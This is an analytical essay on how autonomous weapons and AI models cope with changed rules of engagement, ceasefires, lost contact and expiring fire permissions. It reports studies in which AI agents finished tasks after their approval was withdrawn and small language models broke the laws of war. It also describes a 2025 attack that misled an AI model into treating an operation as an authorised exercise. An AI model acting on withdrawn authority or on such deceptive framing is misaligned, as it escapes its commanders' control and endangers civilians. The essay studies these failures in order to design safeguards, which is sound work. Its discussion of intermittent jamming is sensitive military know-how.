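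### Testing autonomy against military values

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to measure how well autonomous weapons follow such rules. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations to develop benchmarks under its ASIMOV programme. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it, judged by "military operational values", which include following the commander's intent. The programme's manager called the work "wildly aspirational" and did not know whether it was possible.

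*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded benchmark of this kind. Several members of the team work for Kitware, one of the seven contractors. They tested a simulated drone that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marked them. They generated 215 configurations that varied in the amount of concealment and in the number and distance of civilians. The drone classified civilians and enemy forces well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easier configurations, and the team concluded that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be.

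This result is useful because the drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. The scoring needs care, though. In the team's worked example, failing an easy task raises a system's score from 30 to 50, because the formula takes the lowest difficulty among the tasks the system passed. A separate confidence figure drops from 100 to 66 percent, but anyone who reads only the main score would think the system had improved.

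Diller and colleagues also changed the priority of the drone's targets between runs, and the drone searched in a different order. A test of changed ROE would have to switch the priorities while the drone was already on its way to a target.

### Language models when the rules change

Large language models do not yet apply fixed rules reliably, so their ability to read an order in ordinary English does not remove the need for formal rules. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The leading closed models mostly kept to the law, but small models that could run on a weapon's own computer had violation rates of up to nearly 70 percent. Compressing models to save memory made them perform much worse, while asking them to reason explicitly helped. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on military doctrine,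 including ROE, and also found serious gaps.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed a language model's military ROE mid-task. The closest evidence comes from civilian software.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested what AI agents do when someone withdraws approval or changes a condition after they have started work. In the 14 cases where the agents had tools that could have revealed the change, Gemma completed the task without authority in 13, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 cases it answered. These are small numbers from office-style tasks, but even the best model completed the task without authority in more than half of its cases.

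A model may follow outdated rules partly because old instructions remain in its working text. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found that open-source models sometimes answered with an outdated value even though the researchers could still recover the current one from inside the model. A model gives different amounts of attention to different parts of its text, and several old values together can outweigh the new one. If a model divides its attention equally among four old versions of a rule and the current version, the current version gets only 20 percent.

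The US Army's advice to destroy old ROE cards therefore makes sense for language models too. Engineers should delete superseded rules from the model's working text and archive them elsewhere for investigators. They should also have separate software check the rules in force at the moment of action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes this check, which is close to what Arkin's governor does. A language model could still help by translating a new order into formal rules for a lawyer and an engineer to check before anyone loads them.

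The missing military experiment would be fairly easy to design. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests customer-support agents, updates the company's rules and repeats the earlier cases. It separately scores cases under changed, unchanged and new rules. Researchers could order a simulated weapon to cease fire before it finds a target, after it has chosen one, and just before it fires, and count the shots that follow. They should include cases in which the weapon must still defend soldiers, because otherwise a weapon that stopped firing altogether would get a perfect score.

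## Detecting a change that nobody has announced

Even a weapon that obeyed every ceasefire order instantly would have to handle changes that no order announces, such as families returning to an evacuated street or a former barracks building becoming a school. Sensors can detect some of these changes, given enough time and data. But they only detect that the data has changed, and someone still has to work out whether that alters what the weapon may do.

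### What a camera can show

The armed man at the roadside looked the same in wartime, after the peace agreement and during the flood. In Najaf, friendly militiamen were openly carrying AK-47s in the streets when the rules tightened, so software that judged by the number of rifles would have reported that the fighting was continuing.

A scene can also change completely while the rules of engagement stay the same. If snow falls or a tank crew covers its turret with tyres, the software may no longer recognise the tank, but the tank is as lawful a target as before.

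Sensors are more useful for checking the assumptions behind a rule than for detecting a change in the rule itself. A drone's camera cannot check whether a government has signed a ceasefire, but it can look for civilians in a district. If a commander has permitted attacks in the belief that everyone has left, and the drone starts to see people hanging out washing, the commander needs to know.

A system can detect some changes from a single sign, such as the first shell to land on a base, without statistics. Other changes are gradual, and any one observation could be due to chance.

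### How quickly software could notice

Suppose a drone watches a district during a war, and 60 percent of the people it sees are armed. Then the fighting dies down and the share falls to 20 percent. One unarmed person is only weak evidence of the change, because 40 percent of people were unarmed before. The software has to add up evidence from successive sightings until it is strong enough to conclude that the share has fallen.

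A standard method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The software keeps a running score and updates it after each observation:

S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + log-likelihood ratio)

S_t is the score after observation number t. The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of how probable the observation is under the new conditions, divided by how probable it is under the old ones. Here the two possible observations work out as follows:

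- **An unarmed person** is twice as likely under the new conditions (80 percent against 40), so the score rises by ln 2, about 0.69.
- **An armed person** is a third as likely (20 percent against 60), so the score falls by ln 3, about 1.10.

If the drone sees two unarmed people, then an armed one, then another unarmed one, the score goes to 0.69, 1.39, 0.29 and 0.98. The "max" stops the score from dropping below zero, so months of wartime observations can't build up a large negative score that would delay the detection of a change. The software raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, h.

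A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer wait to detect a real change. With h = ln 1000, about 6.9, the software makes at least 1,000 observations on average before it raises a false alarm. After a real change, the score rises by an average of 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about 0.33 per observation. Dividing 6.9 by 0.33 gives an average delay of about 21 observations. The shortest possible delay is ten observations, if all ten are of unarmed people.

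If the drone sees a new person every two minutes, 21 observations take 42 minutes. A drone that relied on inference might keep attacking for that long after a ceasefire began, while a radio order could reach it in seconds. The delay would probably be longer in practice, because militias rarely put down their rifles the moment a ceasefire begins.

The calculation also makes detection look easier than it would be on a real street. It treats each person as separate evidence, but ten people leaving a wedding together are closer to one observation than to ten. The engineers also had to guess in advance what the new conditions would look like. If the armed share falls only to 50 percent, the score tends to go down, and the alarm comes late or never. Fighters who know that the drone counts rifles can leave them indoors, as Hamas fighters in Shejaiya already did between attacks.

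CUSUM is still worth running, because families may drift back to a district without anyone sending the system a new order. Whoever approved the assumption should get the alarm and the pictures that triggered it, since a sudden rise in the number of rifles might mean either that a militia is about to attack or that hunting season has started.

### A thousand encounters

An autonomous weapon also has to classify each person or vehicle it encounters. Suppose it has 1,000 encounters in a day of combat, and 10 of them are with protected people, such as wounded fighters or civilians. Suppose also that its software flags 95 percent of the protected people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

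On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 protected people and 49.5 of the other 990, so only 16 percent of its 59 flags will be correct. It will miss an average of one protected person every two days.

About five in every six of these flags will be false. A human reviewer may naturally start clearing them quickly, and the correct one will look much like the false ones. Automation bias makes people trust a system too much, but after repeated false alarms they can learn to ignore it.

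An army with 500 such systems would get 29,500 flags a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 983 hours, or 123 operators working a full eight-hour shift without breaks. The systems would still miss about 250 protected people a day. These misses would probably follow a pattern, because all 500 systems run the same software. If that software has trouble with people lying down, all of the systems will tend to miss the wounded.

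Engineers could make the software less sensitive. Suppose that cuts false flags to 1 percent but lowers detection to 80 percent. The 500 systems would then produce about 9,000 flags, nearly half of them correct, and the operators' work would fall to around 300 hours. But the systems would miss 1,000 protected people instead of 250. Somebody in the army would have to decide whether saving 680 hours of staff time justifies missing 750 more protected people, and that decision could easily be made without anyone noticing when an engineer sets the software's sensitivity.

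A ceasefire changes the figures far more than any setting could. The people in the street may be the same, but the rules of engagement (ROE) now protect nearly all of them. Suppose the ROE still permit attacks on only 10 in 1,000, because those 10 are shooting at the patrol. Suppose also, generously, that the detector remains as accurate as before.

| Per 1,000 encounters | During combat | After the ceasefire |
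|---|---|---|
| Protected people | 10 | 990 |
| Flags | 59 | 941 |
| Protected people missed | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of unflagged people who are protected | 0.05% | 84% |

An unflagged person is almost certainly a lawful target during combat but probably protected after the ceasefire, even though the software and its error rates have not changed. A weapon that kept treating "no flag" as permission would attack about 50 of every 1,000 protected people it encountered. Passing tests under combat rules therefore does not qualify a detector for use in a ceasefire, and the difference comes from an order that the detector cannot detect.

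### The cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake

A weapon that deferred every decision to a human would avoid most mistakes but be useless against an incoming missile. When it should defer depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause.

Call the probability that the target is protected p, the cost of striking a protected target W, and the cost of delaying an attack on a lawful one D. If the weapon fires at once, its expected cost is p × W, because it does harm only when the target is protected. If it defers, and the human then decides correctly, the expected cost is (1 − p) × D, because delay matters only when the target is a real enemy. Deferring is better when p × W is the larger of the two, which happens when

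p > D / (W + D)

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose one has found a truck, and its commander considers killing a family 200 times worse than letting an enemy truck get away. The drone should then defer if the chance that the truck is protected is above a threshold of 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. In the combat column of the table, flagged targets have a 16 percent chance of being protected, so the drone defers. Unflagged ones have a 0.05 percent chance, so it may fire. After the ceasefire, even unflagged targets are far above the threshold, so the drone has to defer every time.

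A point-defence gun shoots down missiles in their last seconds of flight towards a ship or base. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 sailors, while a mistaken shot would kill the two crew of a friendly jet. The threshold for holding fire is then 20/22, or 91 percent. If the ship is near a civilian air route and the object could be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold falls to 9 percent, so the gun needs a different setting there.

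The 91 percent figure shows a flaw in the formula, which would allow the gun to fire at an object that was 90 percent likely to be friendly, simply because the sailors outnumber the aircrew. No commander should accept that, and the law doesn't work by subtracting deaths in this way. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Commanders could use the formula to make a weapon more cautious than the law requires, but they need an upper limit on p that no estimate of harm can raise.

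The formula also assumes that the human gets the answer right. If the human catches only half of the mistakes, deferral prevents half as much harm, and the loitering munition's threshold roughly doubles, to 1 percent. By the formula, a weapon with a poor supervisor should therefore defer less often, but it would be better to ground the weapon until the supervisor has a way to check, which the ground commander at Kunduz did not have.

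If the loitering munition gets no reply, it can keep circling or fly home. The gun can't wait for one, because the missile will have hit by the time anyone notices the silence. A commander therefore has to decide beforehand whether the sky is clear enough of friendly aircraft to switch the gun on.

### Software that is confidently wrong

All of this depends on the software's estimate of p being reasonably accurate, and that estimate is least reliable when conditions are unlike those in training. According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while reporting 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If a commander had set that system to defer whenever its confidence fell below 85 percent, it would have referred hardly any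 decisions to the commander.

Engineers have two common ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. The simpler one treats low confidence as a warning, but this can fail, as the Air Force system shows. A classifier trained on tanks and trucks learns whatever features separate the two, perhaps tracks and a long barrel. It may then label a tracked farm machine with a long unloading pipe as a tank, with high confidence, because its training included no farm machines.

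The other way is to compare each new input with the training examples in the model's numerical representation, and raise a warning when it lies far from all of them. This would catch some of the farm machines. It would also raise false warnings after the first snow, because tanks would look different from those in the training examples. It would miss a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender, because a tank with open hatches closely resembles tanks in the training examples.

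A more ambitious approach is to train the software when to defer to a human. Engineers collect past cases with the machine's answer, a human's answer and the correct answer, then train a second model to send a case to the human when the human is more likely to be right. The model might learn that people are better than the machine at reading gestures in daylight but no better at reading radar tracks. The human answers have to come from people working at a realistic pace, because a model trained on the judgements of rested analysts would overrate an operator who has just cleared 200 flags.

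It is also hard to find out what really happened in war. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". An army that does not find out whom it killed has no data to train such a model or test whether it works.

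Results from 2026 give little reason to expect that AI systems will stop and ask unprompted. Agents often finished office-style tasks after someone had withdrawn approval, and the simulated drone in the DARPA-funded benchmark marked targets close to civilians. Neither experiment involved training a system to defer, and such training might improve the results.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch information that looks ordinary and is simply out of date.

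### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) found that the missiles also hit a clinic and other nearby buildings, and that the pattern suggested a precision attack on the military complex next to the school.

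The school stood on land that had once been part of that complex. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. By 2017 the school apparently had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. But US databases continued to list the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

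One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. As with the hostages' signs in Shejaiya, somebody had the information but nobody acted on it, in this case for seven years.

Planners then entered the site, with many others, into the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. The system listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Bloomberg's sources, some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why.

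Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since it may be that nobody had ordered one.

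Other accounts blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes this view to its sources and notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials had ignored warnings that the target intelligence was years out of date.

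These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left the record uncorrected, and others trusted software to catch errors it may never have been built to catch. Few people were left whose job was to object, and no one on the teams working to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. Torpey reports that those teams had shrunk by about 90 percent across the Defense Department, and from ten people to one at U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign.

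Nearly everything known about the causes still comes from anonymous officials. In March President Trump said he believed that Iran had struck the school. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

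In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The Defense Department declined to comment.

The Minab case is relevant even though Maven is not an autonomous weapon and no ROE changed there, because an autonomous weapon using the same record would have had the same fault. Its mission parameters would have listed the site as military, and its nose camera would have shown a building where the record listed one, so the image would not have exposed the error.

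Delay would also have done unusually little harm, because a building can't drive away while an analyst checks it, as a missile launcher can. Fixed targets with old records should therefore have been the first to go back to a human, by the reasoning behind the deferral threshold. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, but that is a stronger argument for hitting launchers and command posts at once than for hitting every building on the list that day.

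The United States also chose when the war began, so it could have checked the sites first. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of each site, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about ten hours for a team of 50. Software could shorten this by sorting the records by age and flagging places where new walls had gone up. Many of the flags would be for sheds and car parks, but an analyst checking the Minab site would have seen a playground.

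## Withdrawing and restoring a weapon's permission to fire

After software flags an old record or an unfamiliar scene, the weapon needs a rule for what it may still do. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed one in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. Oktenli writes that only commanders and operators have legal authority, but that every autonomous weapon has a permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input.

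These actions include firing, navigating, transmitting, tracking a target and recommending an attack. Oktenli would have designers list the evidence each action depends on. Firing might require a reliable position, a steady view of the target and a current list of protected sites, while flying home requires only a reliable position.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Suppose a loitering munition loses its radio link while smoke hides the ground, and rightly loses its permission to fire. Then the smoke thins and the link flickers back. If the software restored permission at the first good reading, the weapon could fire because of one clear image after 30 seconds of bad ones. Oktenli would make it wait for good evidence that lasts, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator, or some combination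 of these.

Waiting also prevents what Oktenli calls permission flapping, in which a weapon repeatedly loses and regains a permission because the strength of its evidence keeps crossing a threshold. If the software requires 90 percent confidence to fire and gets readings of 91, 89, 92, 88 and 91 percent, the permission switches four times, and the weapon could fire during any of the three readings above 90 percent.

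Engineers prevent this kind of switching with hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat may start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. Similarly, the weapon could lose its permission below 90 percent and regain it only after 30 seconds above 95.

An enemy could exploit flapping by switching off a jammer for two seconds whenever a decoy is in view. A 30-second wait before restoring permission prevents this, but it also makes the weapon easier to disarm, because a short burst of jamming every 29 seconds could keep the wait from ever finishing. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. Letting an operator or a second sensor restore the permission sooner would help, as long as the second sensor doesn't share the first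 one's faults. In 2003, for example, several Patriot radars may have shown the same false missile.

So far, the evidence that the approach works comes from Oktenli's own simulations. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, reports 350 runs. A system with four permission levels and slow recovery took unsafe actions 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for a simple on-off threshold. Oktenli proposed testing the system on a small rover built from $484 of parts. The test would count an action as unsafe if it broke the current limit on speed or turning, so even a good result would reveal little about when a weapon should fire.

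Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) describes software that weighs five kinds of evidence before restoring permissions, including confirmation from an operator and the time since the lockout began. The remaining gaps listed in the paper include the lack of a formal proof that nothing can bypass the software.

### Tying each permission to its evidence

Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it, including the view of the target, the version of the recognition software and the policy in force. If a drone gets permission at 17:58 to attack a truck under version 12 of its rules of engagement (ROE), and version 13 arrives a minute later, the old permission must not carry over.

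Designers have to decide which changes cancel a weapon's permission to fire. If every change did, the weapon could never fire, because its camera produces a new image many times a second. A new version of the rules or a different target truck should always cancel the permission, while a new image of the same truck should only trigger a quick recheck.

In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argued that this check, like Arkin's governor, should sit outside the AI model that plans the weapon's actions. The article cites a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers misled an AI model into treating their operation as an authorised defensive exercise. An enemy might likewise mislead a model into treating a ceasefire as over, but false claims of this kind would not affect a separate program that only compares version numbers and signatures. Oktenli would have the weapon abort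 if permission for a high-stakes action doesn't arrive within a set time.

### A ceasefire at 18:00

Oktenli mainly addresses jamming and failing sensors, but the same approach can extend to ordered changes in the ROE. The weapon would need recent proof that its ROE are still in force, just as it needs a recent position.

Suppose an army launches ten loitering munitions at 17:00 to attack military trucks on a supply road for two hours. At 17:40 headquarters learns that a ceasefire will start at 18:00, and it orders the drones to stop attacking then. Seven acknowledge the order. The other three don't reply, and headquarters can't tell whether they received it. What they do next depends on how their designers programmed them to act when they lose contact.

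| Response to lost contact | What the silent drones do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Attack trucks until 19:00 | Up to an hour of attacks during the ceasefire |
| Return | Fly home as soon as they lose contact | A jammer can empty the sky, and a drone crossing the front line at 18:05 may look like an attack |
| Hold fire | Circle and watch | Every short break in contact interrupts the mission |
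| Let permission expire | Attack until a set time after the last renewal, then hold fire | Some attacks may still come after 18:00, and some drones will stop for no good reason |

Commanders can choose how long a drone's permission to fire lasts after it loses contact. The permission can last for the rest of the mission, expire at once so that the drone holds fire, or expire after some time in between.

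A weapon whose permission to fire expires also stops firing if a renewal message is lost, whereas one that relies on a recall order keeps firing if that order is lost.

If headquarters knows before launch that a ceasefire will start at 18:00, it can set every permission to end then. Renewals are for changes that come up after launch. The weapon should measure the time since its last renewal with its own clock, because an enemy can fake satellite signals. Even a cheap clock that is off by 100 parts per million gains or loses only about a third of a second in an hour.

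Regaining contact should not restore the permission. If a drone that lost contact with headquarters reconnects at 18:25, it should first receive the current rules, which now forbid the attack. Some loitering munitions cannot land, so planners need to choose an empty place where one can come down with its warhead disarmed.

### How long a permission should last

Suppose headquarters sends a renewal every ten minutes and each message has a 20 percent chance of failing. A ten-minute permission allows one renewal attempt, so it lapses wrongly 20 percent of the time. A thirty-minute permission allows three attempts, which all fail only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Over an hour, with six renewal attempts, a drone's chance of at least one wrongful lapse is 74 percent with the shorter permission and about 3 percent with the longer one.

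But the longer permission can last further into the ceasefire. A drone that received its last renewal just before 17:40 stops attacking by 17:50 if the permission lasts ten minutes, but can continue until almost 18:10 if it lasts thirty. To be sure that every drone out of contact has stopped in time, commanders need at least as much notice of a ceasefire as the longest permission held by any drone in flight, so a government whose weapons have two-hour permissions can't credibly promise a ceasefire in ten minutes.

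Headquarters could try to get both benefits by sending three messages within ten minutes. This works if the failures are independent, as when random static causes them. Jamming makes failures correlated, because the jamming that blocked the first message is probably still blocking the second. If the first message has a 20 percent chance of failing and each failure makes the next one 90 percent likely, all three fail about 16 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is only slightly better than sending one message.

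Jamming can also disarm many weapons at once. If an army has 100 drones with thirty-minute permissions and the failures are independent, it should expect about one drone to miss any given three renewals in a row. But a jammer that covers the whole road could disarm them all. Even this example's 20 percent chance of missing a renewal may be optimistic. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations.

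### The 1907 rule on naval mines

International law has a precedent for permissions that expire. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so if they miss their target.

The rule on anchored mines resembles a limit on a weapon's area, and the rule on unanchored mines resembles a permission that expires. The hour that the second rule allows might be too long for a drone. A mine drifting on a two-knot current travels less than four kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could travel 100. A drone's time limit therefore has to be combined with a limit on area.

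Under another article, countries that stop watching their anchored mines must warn shipowners and other governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. An army that has lost contact with its drones could give a similar warning. If it knows that three drones may keep attacking until 18:10, it can ask the other side to keep trucks off the road until then. If the drones' permission to fire never expired, the army could not tell the other side when the road would be safe from them.

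The convention is a weak legal precedent. It applied only to wars in which every country fighting had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war and is strictly relevant only to automatic contact mines, though it has influenced customary law. Still, governments agreed more than a century ago that some weapons should become harmless once nobody controls them, even though this meant losing the use of them.

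### Orders that are forged, conflicting or from the wrong level

A weapon that gets a reply still has to check who sent it. A digital signature can prove that a message came from headquarters, but an enemy could record a genuine renewal at 17:35 and replay it at 18:10. Each message needs a number and a time so that the weapon can reject old ones. Signatures also fail if someone captures a radio that contains the signing keys. For an order that loosens the rules, the weapon could require a second signature from another headquarters.

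Forged orders to stop are also a threat, because an enemy could announce a false ceasefire just before attacking. But a system that requires perfect proof could ignore a desperate call over an open radio channel, like the one to the USS *Gettysburg* to stop shooting. A loitering munition could reasonably pause for a minute or two on an unproven request and ask headquarters to confirm it. A ship's defences against missiles can't wait that long, so a human on board would have to judge the call.

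A genuine order may also come from the wrong level of command. Software can enforce the principle that lower commanders may tighten the rules but not loosen them. A lieutenant whose platoon is moving onto the road could stop the drones from attacking there, but only the headquarters that holds the authority could add a new type of target.

Deferring to commanders is hardest when two valid orders conflict. Suppose one headquarters orders a ceasefire from 18:00, and another of equal rank orders the drones to keep attacking until 18:30. Asking either headquarters would only produce the same order again. The weapon should suspend the disputed permission and refer the question to a superior of both whom planners named in advance. If that superior doesn't answer, the permission should stay suspended.

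Alliances make conflicts like this more likely. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), also by Oktenli, describes naval exercises in which Australia, Britain and the United States showed that they could control one another's autonomous systems. One country's rules may let a system fire where another's would not. Oktenli wants allies to publish what their systems may do and to adopt a common, tested procedure for halting any of them.

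The common halt is the better idea. Publishing the rules in full could show an enemy where an alliance would hesitate, a danger Oktenli also raises, so it would be safer to share the details only among allies. An officer from one country shouldn't be able to loosen an ally's rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Australian commanders answer to Australian law, whatever targeting standard a partner uses.

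### Whether a machine should refuse an order

Even an authentic order from the right commander may be unlawful. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to torture a prisoner. Grimal and Pollard argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that machines should refuse such orders too.

Grimal and Pollard found that countries differ on which orders a soldier should refuse. American doctrine mainly distinguishes lawful from unlawful orders, while German soldiers should also refuse orders that violate human dignity or serve no military purpose. In 2006 an American lieutenant refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war unlawful. The courts rejected that defence, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005 a German court had acquitted a major who refused to work on a NATO computer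 project that might have supported the same war. Machines that followed each country's doctrine might therefore respond differently to the same order.

For their own test, Grimal and Pollard propose four stages:

1. Authenticate the order.
2. Check that the target is military, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive and that the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
3. Compare the order with other law and with the ROE.
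4. Carry out the order while repeating the checks, or refuse it.

A machine can refuse an order in three ways. In passive refusal, it reports the problem and allows a similar order. In active refusal, it rejects the order but will consider similar ones. In preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

Suppose an officer orders one of the drones to attack a military truck at 18:10. A drone that refused only manifestly unlawful orders might obey, because the truck could still be a military target. The third stage should identify the order as a violation, because the ROE now include the ceasefire. Active refusal suits this case best because the drone rejects the order but will accept a new one from an authority that can end the ceasefire. Preventative refusal could leave the drone useless if the fighting resumes.

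Grimal and Pollard seem too optimistic in expecting the machine to detect when an order is motivated by revenge or self-preservation, since a message containing coordinates and a time reveals little about motives. Their proposed checks would also have approved the strike on the Minab school, because the record was out of date.

A machine should be able to refuse orders to use force but not genuine orders to stop. If software could reject a ceasefire because it judged that nearby troops were in danger, it would be loosening its own rules. Whoever drafts the ceasefire should decide beforehand whether the weapon may still defend those troops.

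In the article's most extreme scenario, a nuclear submarine receives a launch order and then loses contact, possibly in the middle of an update. Grimal and Pollard prefer passive refusal here, in which the software warns the submarine's commander and the commander decides. A drone that has lost contact may also have an outdated order, but it has nobody on board to warn, so it has to hold fire.

### Acting on the commander's intent

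In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving machines more freedom when they lose contact with humans. They object to "meaningful human control" because they take it to require direct human supervision, which depends on a link that an enemy can jam. Under their alternative, "meaningful human command", the commander states a mission's purpose and limits, as many Western armies already do for human subordinates, and the machine works out how to achieve that purpose.

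In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, an unmanned vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to prefer concealment over speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message reporting this doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success.

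The vehicle gained freedom when it lost contact, whereas Oktenli's weapon would lose its permission to fire. Both responses can be right because the actions differ. The detour risked a breakdown, but waiting could have killed the patient, and the vehicle could still turn back. If a drone attacks a target outside its limits and asks for approval afterwards, a refusal cannot undo the attack.

The commander's order was also ambiguous, because it required the vehicle to notify the commander but didn't state whether to wait for an answer. Every such limit should specify what the machine does if nobody replies. Hepworth and colleagues trace the term "meaningful human command" to a researcher named Devitt, whose version comes closer to meeting this requirement. It uses instructions modelled on the advance directives that patients write in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

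A ceasefire exposes another problem with relying on intent. At 17:00 the commander wanted the drones to stop the trucks, but by 18:00 wants the trucks left alone. The more accurately a drone that has lost contact models the original intent, the more effectively it will pursue an aim the commander has given up. Any extra freedom given to a drone that has lost contact should therefore cover movement, not firing.

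### Jamming that creates a safe area

The obvious objection is that an enemy who knows that jamming disarms a weapon will jam constantly to create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and that a disarmed weapon can still watch, relay data or track a target. The weapon could also keep its permission to attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agree.

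This reply is only partly convincing. A disarmed drone can't stop a column of tanks by watching it. Drones without a constant human link have become fairly common in Ukraine, as Small Wars Journal notes, and an army that disarmed all of them might lose ground to one that didn't. Most breaks in contact will also be unrelated to a change in the rules. If a ceasefire begins during only one in 1,000 of them, immediate expiry would disarm the weapon unnecessarily in the other 999.

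How long a permission lasts should depend on the target and on how likely the rules are to change. Permission to attack tanks at the front, in an area that civilians left long ago, might last the whole mission, while permission to attack trucks on a road that civilians also use might last ten minutes. Headquarters should shorten both while negotiators are discussing a ceasefire, even though this makes jamming more effective. Continuous jamming, however, gives off a signal that an army can use to find and attack the jammer.

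### Holding fire when friendly lives are at risk

Holding fire can also lead to friendly deaths. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* warns that requiring a human to approve every interception during a mass drone attack can cause more casualties than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. If 40 drones arrive within two minutes and a human needs five seconds to approve each shot, the human can approve only 24 shots, and 16 drones get through.

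Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a US law that would guarantee humans at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal includes waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defence, and this example suggests the exclusion is necessary.

Defensive permissions can safely last longer than offensive ones. A ceasefire need not forbid shooting down an incoming missile, and defensive weapons usually have a much higher deferral threshold. A gun that loses contact with a distant headquarters could keep its defensive permission as long as its own radar works and someone on the base can switch it off.

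The harder case is a drone that attacks enemy forces to protect troops who are about to be overrun. If its permission expires during the fight, soldiers may die. Planners could let the troops' commander renew the permission over a short-range radio, which is harder to jam than a link to a distant headquarters. The renewed permission would cover only the defence of those troops, so the commander could not use it to resume attacks along the whole road.

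### Approving renewals by habit

Renewals protect nobody if operators approve them out of habit. An operator supervising 50 drones with ten-minute permissions would receive 300 requests an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Nearly all would be routine, and the operator would soon start approving them without reading them. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that military AI systems often satisfy a formal requirement for human oversight while automation bias and incentives undermine that oversight.

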